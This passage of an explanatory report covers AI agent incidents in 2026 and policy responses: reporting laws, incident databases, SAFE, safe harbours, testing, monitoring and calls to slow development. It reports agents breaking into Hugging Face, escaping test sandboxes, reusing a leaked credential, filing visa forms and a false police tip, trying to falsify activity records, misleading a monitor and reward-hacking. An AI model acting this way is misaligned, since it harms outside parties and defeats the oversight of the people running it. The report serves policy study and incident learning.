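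Anthropic cannot credit all of this improvement to lessons from the incidents. It had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated them, and it attributes the decline to training changes made for other reasons. The simulations are also hard to interpret, because in the reconstruction the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

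Anthropic also used a simplified imitation of the attack on Hugging Face to test whether its own models would repeat it. None of its current models did, but a version of an older model that researchers had trained to cheat for rewards attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic can run this test before every release, which is one way to apply the lesson of a competitor's incident to later models.

Outside testers have run into similar problems, and lessons that stay inside an AI company do not protect them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, took two unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one, it reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. The institute thought unclear instructions about using the internet might have contributed, as they had in some of Anthropic's cases.

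Every event in the table began before 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The later disclosures, including those in autumn, came from better searches of old records, so they don't show that agents were misbehaving more often or that the new precautions failed. A few months without reported incidents would not show that the precautions had worked, either. The false police tip took 72 days to find and the first visa forms about 13 months, so an agent could have done something similar in October without anyone knowing by the end of the year.

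## What must be reported about AI incidents, and what can the reports show?

Hugging Face itself discovered the July 2026 break-in, but the public learned of many other agent incidents only because an AI company chose to disclose them. Laws in Europe and the United States now require AI developers to report some incidents. Most of these requirements apply only after serious harm, so they don't cover many events that developers could learn from.

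### What the public databases contain

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, usually with a link to a news story, and its editors decide whether to add it. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The OECD launched a monitor in 2023 that uses software to search the web for news of AI failures and classify them. In April 2026 Santoro wrote that the monitor listed thousands of harms.

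Both collections depend on what journalists find out and consider worth covering. A driverless car that hits someone makes the news, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by software may never know that software was involved.

News stories also rarely explain why a system failed. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that public databases often lack the information needed for learning, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than from companies or government. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, so a reader can learn that an agent deleted a company's code but not what the agent was trying to do.

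These records can still help a developer check whether a kind of failure has happened before, but they are much less useful for finding out how common it is.

### The denominator problem

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the denominator. Suppose people run an AI agent a billion times in one year and report 100 incidents. The next year they run it three billion times and report 200. Reports have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from one per 10 million runs to one per 15 million.

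Even this comparison assumes that people report the same share of incidents each year. If they reported half of them in the first year and a quarter in the second, there were 200 incidents and then 800, and the rate rose by a third. Unless readers know both the exposure and the share of incidents reported, they can't tell from the second year's 200 reports whether the agent became safer or more dangerous.

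Investigators can estimate how many incidents they are missing if they have two separate sources. Suppose a company's monitors find $n_1$ incidents, outsiders report $n_2$, and $m$ incidents appear on both lists. If the two sources are independent, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With 60 incidents from the monitors, 40 from outsiders and 24 on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 76 incidents, so about 24 are on neither. The true total is probably higher, because monitors and outsiders both tend to notice the most conspicuous cases.

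This is one reason to collect reports from many kinds of people. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Most of these reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI incidents.

AI also lacks an agreed unit of exposure. For medical AI, Santoro discusses counting model outputs, clinical decisions that a model informs, or patient visits during which a model is running. Ten patients might be harmed during 1,000 such visits, in which doctors make 5,000 decisions with AI advice and the models produce 200,000 outputs. The harm rate would then be 1% per visit, 0.2% per decision or 0.005% per output. A manufacturer and a patients' group could each choose the rate that suited them.

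None of these rates would prove that AI caused the harm. As with Vioxx, proving that would require a comparison with similar patients whom doctors treated without AI.

For agents, a reasonable starting point would be the number of runs with access to real tools, which developers can count. Anthropic published a similar figure for its tests, but the reporting laws described below do not require one for products.

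### Who has a legal duty to report?

The table lists the main reporting duties in Europe and the United States as of late 2026. Sidhu and colleagues compare the legal definitions in more detail.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No routine publication |
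| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches | No routine publication |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
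| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | California's definition | 72 hours | Annual report by a state office |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, with no precise definition | Immediately | No set procedure |

Article 73 covers uses that the EU considers high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for these uses until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

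The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
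- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

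Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. New York lowered its threshold considerably by adopting California's definition, since an earlier version of its law required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

### What the US government asks for

Congress has not passed a law on reporting AI incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration's framework for overseeing advanced models also had no process for public incident reports. The White House showed the final text to company representatives in August but did not let them copy or photograph it.

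The administration became more demanding in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted US visa forms and a false police tip. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It said it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the group named no penalties and did not explain how it would check compliance. At its first formal meeting, the group assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process.

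On 16 October three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a control incident broadly, so the operator's limits can be implicit and the agent's actions need not affect anyone outside the company. If a model submitted a real visa form during an exercise, that could therefore count as a control incident even if the model's instructions had not forbidden it. An event counts as a near miss only if it created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

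The guidance does not count actions that an attacker causes through *prompt injection*, planting instructions where an agent will read them, such as in an email. TechRadar's contributor criticises this exclusion and argues that the guidance neglects victims. By his account, about half of the incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. Separating these attacks from cases where an agent oversteps its limits by itself helps engineers, because the two need different fixes, but it matters little to the owner of a computer that an agent broke into.

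A company that follows the guidance takes three steps after an incident, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. First, it notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including organisations that were not the final target. Second, it makes any legally required reports and voluntarily tells NIST and the NSA about the agent's unsanctioned actions and the likely explanation. Third, it shares information with the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that public disclosure should come as early as feasible, where appropriate.

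### Would the rules have caught the Hugging Face break-in?

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

The clause on deception comes closest to covering the break-in. Some of the agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and people could argue for months about whether it did. New York's law uses the same definition, so it probably would not have covered the break-in either.

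OpenAI did notify the EU. The EU's code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report, which may explain why a break-in without injuries mattered under the EU's rules but not California's. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's public announcement, and a confidential notice to a regulator might not have prompted that search.

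Short reporting deadlines would not have prevented the worst delays of 2026, because the deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, then told the police nine days later, well within a 15-day deadline. A company that never searches its logs may never have anything to report. Rules could require companies to search their logs regularly and state how long each incident went unnoticed.

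### What GovAI recommends

GovAI proposes seven changes to the state and EU rules. It would make near misses reportable and cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, where most known agent incidents happened. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

One proposal on evidence would require developers to make it easier to identify whose agent did something. Another would specify which data developers must keep. The moderators of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 could delete strange pages, but with better identification they would have known which company to contact.

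GovAI also recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would have to check that they carry out the repairs and that others in the industry learn of the lessons.

Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult because agents test the limits of their surroundings so often that a rule covering every blocked attempt could produce millions of reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests a narrower rule. Before release, a developer would write down its reasons for believing that a system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to the government within 24 hours of discovery.

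Under such a rule, a developer that had relied on a lock would not have to report an agent that tried the locked door and failed. The developer would have to report an agent that reached the internet from a supposedly closed system, even if it did no harm there. The rule would work only if developers made specific claims, because a vague claim is hard to contradict. It would also have to cover unreleased systems to catch incidents like those of 2026.

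### How other industries collect reports

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of them have reporting systems besides independent databases. The main choices are who reports, who receives the reports, how serious an event must be, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens afterwards.

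Five American systems illustrate the range:

| System | Is reporting mandatory? | Who receives reports | Does it include near misses? | Who can see the reporter's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No | NASA, a neutral body | Yes | NASA, which then removes it |
| Rail close-call reporting | No | NASA | Yes | NASA, which then removes it |
| Nuclear plant event reports | Yes, within 60 days | The regulator | Yes, if safety equipment could have failed | The public |
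| Drug side effects | Yes for companies, no for doctors and patients | The regulator | Some medication errors | The regulator |
| Severe workplace injuries | Yes, within 8 hours for a death and 24 for a hospital admission | The regulator | No | The public can see the employer's name |

Mandatory reporting suits events that outsiders can verify. A regulator can find out that a worker died and punish an employer who hid the death, but it can hardly punish a pilot for failing to report a mistake that only the pilot noticed. Reporting systems for minor errors therefore usually rely on people's willingness to report.

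Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from incidents and holding someone responsible for them. One reporting system could in theory do both, but they found this is rare because the goals call for opposite designs. People are reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. An industry may therefore need several systems. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

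Pesticide incident reporting may be a better model than aviation reporting for everyday AI harm, because the people affected are so varied. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments all contribute information about pesticide incidents. Similarly, a chatbot's developer, the company that built an app with it, a school and a parent may each know only part of what happened.

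Confidentiality is harder for AI developers than for pilots. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity by removing the name and flight number from a report, because there are many thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a reader might guess which one had an incident from a few technical details. A receiving body could publish general lessons drawn from several cases, but other developers would then have less detail about what to test for.

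### SAFE, the industry's proposal

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies with more than 120 members, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports and turn them into advice for the industry. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors to the draft proposal. The draft applies to open and proprietary systems and says that no single company should control the findings.

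Members would have to report an AI system that gained unauthorised access to someone else's computers, exposed confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the timetable:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
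| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Channel Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

The draft would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's first breaches. It explicitly requires members to report an incident even if the system believed its surroundings were simulated.

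Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modeled on aviation's reporting system, with the software that runs an agent serving as the flight recorder. But SAFE's members would report to a body their own industry set up, and the draft offers no formal legal protection like the immunity pilots receive. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot who has used the aviation system says they reported because NASA had no power to punish and no interest in assigning blame.

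SAFE's supporters expect the security industry's habit of sharing information about attacks to carry over to AI incidents. An Nvidia security executive reported "very little pushback". But that habit developed largely around attacks by outsiders. Admitting that one's own agent attacked somebody is more embarrassing and more likely to lead to a lawsuit. Companies can also avoid SAFE's duties by not joining. In September the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, and THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) listed SAFE among the alliance's active projects.

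SAFE's main contribution could be reports of near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's article *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that breaches attract publicity, but nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary. Other companies running similar agents could learn from those attempts before one succeeds.

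### Should the law protect companies that report?

In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) notes that the details most useful for preventing another incident, such as what failed and what engineers already knew, can be just as useful to anyone suing or prosecuting the company.

A *safe harbour* limits the punishment or legal liability that a reporter would otherwise face. Danish air traffic controllers reported about 15 events a year when they risked punishment. In the first year after a 2001 law made their reports confidential and protected them from penalties, they reported 980. Most of the increase presumably came from greater willingness to report rather than from more dangerous flying.

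Critics have good reasons to be wary of giving AI companies the same protection. A controller who makes an honest mistake could lose their livelihood, whereas a large company may knowingly accept a risk because it is profitable. If prompt reporting brought immunity, such a company could take the risk and rely on filing a report to avoid penalties. Keeping reports secret could also prevent people from discovering that an AI system had harmed them.

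In the United States, people who sue over an air crash may not use the NTSB's accident report as evidence, but they can prove the facts in other ways. This lets investigators write frankly without taking away victims' right to compensation. A similar rule for AI could keep incident reports out of evidence while leaving the logs and other underlying records available to courts.

Legal protection is easiest to justify for near misses, because nobody needs compensation for harm that did not happen. The protection could exclude deliberate violations and attempts to hide evidence, as aviation's system does. GovAI's suggested pilot scheme seems sensible, since it would show governments, before they commit themselves, whether companies report more.

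Outside researchers need protection too. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) explain that people who find flaws in AI systems lack legal protection and have no suitable place to report them. Many report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company.

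### How a report becomes a lesson

A notice that an agent broke into a company is useful for counting incidents but not for preventing the next one. Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of causes. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent. *Contextual factors* include the agent's task, its tools and the information it received. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's mistakes in interpreting that information or deciding what to do.

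Causes of all three kinds led Anthropic's Mythos 5 to publish a malicious software package during a test. Its training lacked some exercises (a system factor), the test was unintentionally connected to the internet (a contextual factor), and the model's reasoning was biased (a cognitive error).

Investigators need different evidence for each kind of cause:

- *Activity logs* record what the agent read, wrote and did, and in what order.
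- *System documentation and access* let investigators examine how developers trained the model, and try to reproduce the failure.
- *Information about tools* shows what the agent could reach and whether something it used was broken.

Suppose a customer service agent gives a buyer bad advice. The logs may show that the agent requested the buyer's order history and received an error. An investigator might blame the model for guessing unless there is also information about the tool. That information could help the investigator find that the shop's database limits how many requests the agent may make, and raise the limit. The investigator should still ask why the agent gave advice instead of saying that it could not see the order history.

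Keeping all this evidence creates a privacy risk, because records of what people ask an AI system can contain medical, financial and other private information. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names may not be enough, since attackers can sometimes work out whose data it is. A reasonable rule might require developers to keep a limited set of records for everyone, and to preserve everything relevant once they suspect an incident. Developers would still lose some evidence of incidents that nobody suspects for months.

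The EU's code requires developers to analyse the causes of serious incidents and send updates until the incidents are resolved. But a developer that investigates itself may stop at an explanation that suits it. Independent investigators can challenge that explanation if they have access to the model, staff and records. METR and Redwood had only partial access to these at OpenAI.

Someone must then check that the fix works and reaches other developers with the same weakness. The FAA can order every airline to modify an aircraft, but no comparable body can order every AI developer to change how it trains or tests its models. Whether a fix spreads therefore depends on each developer's willingness to act. SAFE hopes to help by publishing tests and settings that companies can use directly.

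### Does reporting reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence that incident reporting makes people safer. A 2015 review by Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues in *The Milbank Quarterly* covered 43 studies of hospital reporting systems. It found some evidence that reports led hospitals to improve their procedures, but little evidence that patients' outcomes improved. This fits the complaints of the healthcare workers mentioned earlier, who said that their reports rarely changed anything. Success is also hard to measure when a better reporting system increases the number of recorded incidents.

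The evidence from aviation is more encouraging but indirect. The studies described earlier found that airlines learn from accidents and some near misses, but they did not compare airlines with and without a reporting system.

Publishing safety records may improve safety by putting pressure on companies. In 2010 Congress required mining companies listed on American stock exchanges to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, though the records were already on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared the affected mines with other mines and found that injuries fell by about 13% and safety citations by 11%, while productivity fell slightly. Investors and managers seem to have taken more notice of the records once they appeared in reports they would read. The result supports public reporting for accountability more than confidential reporting for learning.

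For AI, the best example so far is OpenAI's announcement of its role in the Hugging Face break-in, which led Anthropic to stop its own hacking tests. That may have prevented further breaches, although nobody can know how many.

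## Can lessons be had earlier, or can AI be spread more slowly?

People can prevent a failure from recurring by learning about it sooner or by slowing the spread of the technology. Regulators have done both with other dangerous technologies. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They expected to find that the government had botched the job. Instead they found five sensible strategies, although regulators had rarely applied all of them to the same technology:

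- *Limit the damage* that an error can do, for example by putting reactors inside strong containment buildings.
- *Err on the side of caution* while nobody knows how large the danger is.
- *Test* for the danger instead of waiting for an accident to reveal it.
- *Learn from experience*, which works best if someone has prepared in advance to notice errors and respond.
- *Set priorities*, since no agency can study 60,000 chemicals at once.

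The first two strategies give people time to carry out the others. As they learn more about a danger, they can relax or tighten the original precautions.

### How biologists handled gene splicing

In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. The biochemist Paul Berg cancelled one such experiment after colleagues worried that an infected lab worker might start an epidemic of an unknown disease. In July 1974 a scientific committee asked researchers to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and they did.

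The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued rules in June 1976 that banned six types of experiment and sorted the rest by risk. For the riskiest experiments still allowed, scientists needed laboratories with air locks and equipment for decontaminating the air. They also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so any that escaped would probably die out.

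Researchers then tested the fears behind the rules. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the usual laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within days. Researchers also tried to create a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into bacteria and giving these to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and less often than the virus itself did. Critics replied that this combination was a new way of catching the disease. But the results reassured most experts, and the NIH relaxed its rules in steps until, by spring 1982, it no longer banned any type of experiment.

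Morone and Woodhouse think this worked so well because scientists could contain the worst accident and check their estimates of risk by experiment. Neither was possible with large nuclear reactors. AI agents fall in between. Developers can test them in closed systems, but OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped from theirs in 2026. Developers also have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, because an agent that escapes from a test remains just as capable.

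The process also took nearly eight years, from the committee's request to the end of the last ban. If AI use doubles every six months, it will double about 15 times in a period that long.

Morone and Woodhouse were too optimistic about at least one of their cases. They thought damage to the ozone layer might be somewhat smaller than scientists first expected, but the hole over Antarctica showed that it was much worse.

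### Testing before release

The mouse experiment produced a quick answer because researchers deliberately set up the worst case, and AI developers can do the same. If a failure happens once in a million ordinary runs, a developer needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If testers can construct a situation in which the same failure happens once in a thousand runs, they need only about 3,000. Anthropic ran this kind of test when it imitated the attack on Hugging Face.

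These tests are less reliable when a model recognises them. They understate the danger if the model behaves well because it is being tested, and overstate it if the model acts harmfully because it recognises that nothing in the test is real, as newer Anthropic models may have done in the reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that laboratory tests can find the direct effects of AI but not those that arise as people change their behaviour in response. For example, AI may make it harder for schools to assess students, who may then lose motivation, but it may also give students new ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are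 hard to assess without real use.

Tests are therefore better for answering a specific question than for proving that a system is safe. Morone and Woodhouse make this point about nuclear reactors. Engineers had feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, and small experiments showed that it did not. But even deliberately melting down a full-sized reactor would have shown them only one of the many ways an accident could unfold.

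Outsiders can help by examining training before a model is finished. Six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic similar to that of its employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's Italian news article *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Such access could have been useful at OpenAI earlier in 2026, when training sometimes rewarded agents for probing the limits of their surroundings.

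### Searching old records

AI companies also have records of incidents that nobody has noticed yet, as Anthropic discovered in July, and regular searches would find them sooner. If a company searched its new records every month and recognised what it found, an incident would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it, so with a monthly search the police would have heard about it after 24 days on average instead of 81. If use doubles every six months, the repeat formula gives about 0.1 repeats for a 24-day lag and 0.4 for an 81-day lag.

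People can search only for failures they have thought of. When they learn of a new kind, they have to search the old records again, which is possible only if the company has kept them. Anthropic's first search also left out a whole group of tests, so a company should check its searches by planting known examples and counting how many are found.

### Monitoring agents while they work

*Monitoring* software, which is often an AI model itself, checks what an agent is doing during a run and can stop it before it does more harm.

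False alarms are a major difficulty. Suppose one run in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs but also flags one harmless run in a thousand. A service with a million runs a day would average about 1,000 false alarms a day and 0.9 real ones. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one. A second, more careful check can remove most of the false alarms, but it takes time and may also remove some real ones.

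An agent can also mislead its monitor, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. And monitors get little information about what happens after a conversation ends, so they are poorly suited to detecting whether months of use have harmed someone's mental health.

Someone must also act on an alarm. Morone and Woodhouse call learning from experience the most poorly developed of their five strategies because regulators usually waited for errors before deciding how to respond. OpenAI's plan to end tests automatically if nobody responds would help when staff miss an alarm, but not when they investigate and misjudge it, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in.

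### Holding back risky features

Companies can slow exposure by limiting who may use a model or what it may do. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". It first released the model to a limited set of organisations, starting on 3 September 2026. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

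Restricting these abilities gives people who defend computer systems a chance to prepare before attackers get the same tools. But OpenAI planned to offer the rest of Astra to ChatGPT's paying users within days, which is too little time to notice harms that develop slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

Elon Musk thinks that AI research is unlikely to slow down but that companies can keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse and accidents among customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI.

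### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their internal work in 2026:

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from July | Hacking tests and some of the riskier training | Several weeks | Investigating its incidents and adding safeguards |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Just over two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Strengthening safeguards after the Hugging Face attack |
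| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | Responding to the breach of 20 September |
| Anthropic, November | The first phase of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Improving security and the model's behaviour |

OpenAI's August pause of its largest run was too short for the company to learn everything it needed to know. OpenAI says it restarted the run on 28 August, although The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* described it as still on hold in mid-September. The company told Australia about the Medicare breach 13 days after the restart, and another agent got past its internet restrictions ten days after that.

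*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker commentary hostile to Anthropic, says that no incident prompted the company's November delay, unlike the earlier pauses. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Punto Informatico reports that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, how many Anthropic has fixed and how many it has yet to find.

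*Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news article, reports that both companies have kept releasing advanced models since September and say they want to moderate the pace rather than stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November but, according to Freedom Bunker, has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

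A pause in training does not slow the use of existing models. If use doubles every six months, it still grows by about 17% during a six-week pause. The pause helps mainly by letting developers apply what they have learned before training the next model. Anthropic needed about six weeks to revise its first explanation of the July incidents, so a pause of that length could make a real difference, but it would leave little time to test a remedy.

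### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the whole industry to slow down and gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, which could outrun people's ability to control the results. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which makes him worry that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar tendencies could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not calculate how likely this is.

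Amodei thinks the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He bases his case for slowing down on what researchers could learn from current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight," and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

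He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

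In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for a law. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the law's main parts, including safety tests that would let the government block a dangerous model and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, with an exception for safety research.

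Such a wait is too short for many incidents to come to light by themselves. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, which is longer than the proposed minimum wait and about five times Anthropic's own. But researchers can use the wait to study the new model directly, as biologists did with their weakened bacteria.

### Who opposes the slowdown?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis welcomed the September essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Donald Trump rejected it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article, quotes his reply that "whoever wins AI wins". The article also reports that China's *Global Times* newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without either government's support, the second and third steps would be hard to carry out.

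Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without its competitors' agreement. But Amodei worries that commercial pressure makes such decisions costly, and Meta's delay does not show that companies would keep making them if they were falling behind.

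Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead about regulation. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that regulating the largest companies would let them shape the rules and shut out competitors, and that Amodei does not say how to control the officials in charge.

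Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that even its best safety practices are far from adequate.

### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

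Two economic models help explain why sensible people can disagree about the right pace. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that could make many industries more productive but might also cause serious harm. Society gradually learns how dangerous it is, but some industries that adopt it in the meantime may be unable to switch back. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Unregulated companies will not choose this pace, because they do not bear all the harm they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* says Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on the technology combined with restrictions in particular industries.

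They also conclude that faster progress in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that using AI in some industry brings a benefit of 1 this year but has a 10% chance of also doing damage of 4. People find out at the end of the year whether it is harmful, but an industry that has adopted it cannot give it up. Next year counts for 90% as much as this year.

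Adopting AI now brings an expected gain this year of

$$1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.6$$

If AI turns out to be harmful, an industry that has adopted it is stuck with a net loss of 3 next year, which it would have avoided by waiting. The expected cost of being stuck is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.27$$

The gain is larger than the cost, so the industry should adopt AI now. But suppose AI will be three times as productive next year and would do three times the damage. The cost of being stuck rises to 0.81, while this year's gain is still 0.6, so the industry should wait. An industry that waits misses only the benefits of today's weaker AI, and can still get the larger benefits next year if AI proves safe.

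### When use is the only way to learn

In this example, people find out whether AI is harmful even if nobody uses it. Gans calls this *lab learning* and considers what happens when people can learn only by using AI. In his model, $\mu$ is the chance that AI is harmful and $x_1$ is the share of possible uses that people adopt in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period is also $x_1$. If no harm appears, the chance that AI is harmful falls to

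$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{\mu(1-x_1)}{\mu(1-x_1) + (1-\mu)}$$

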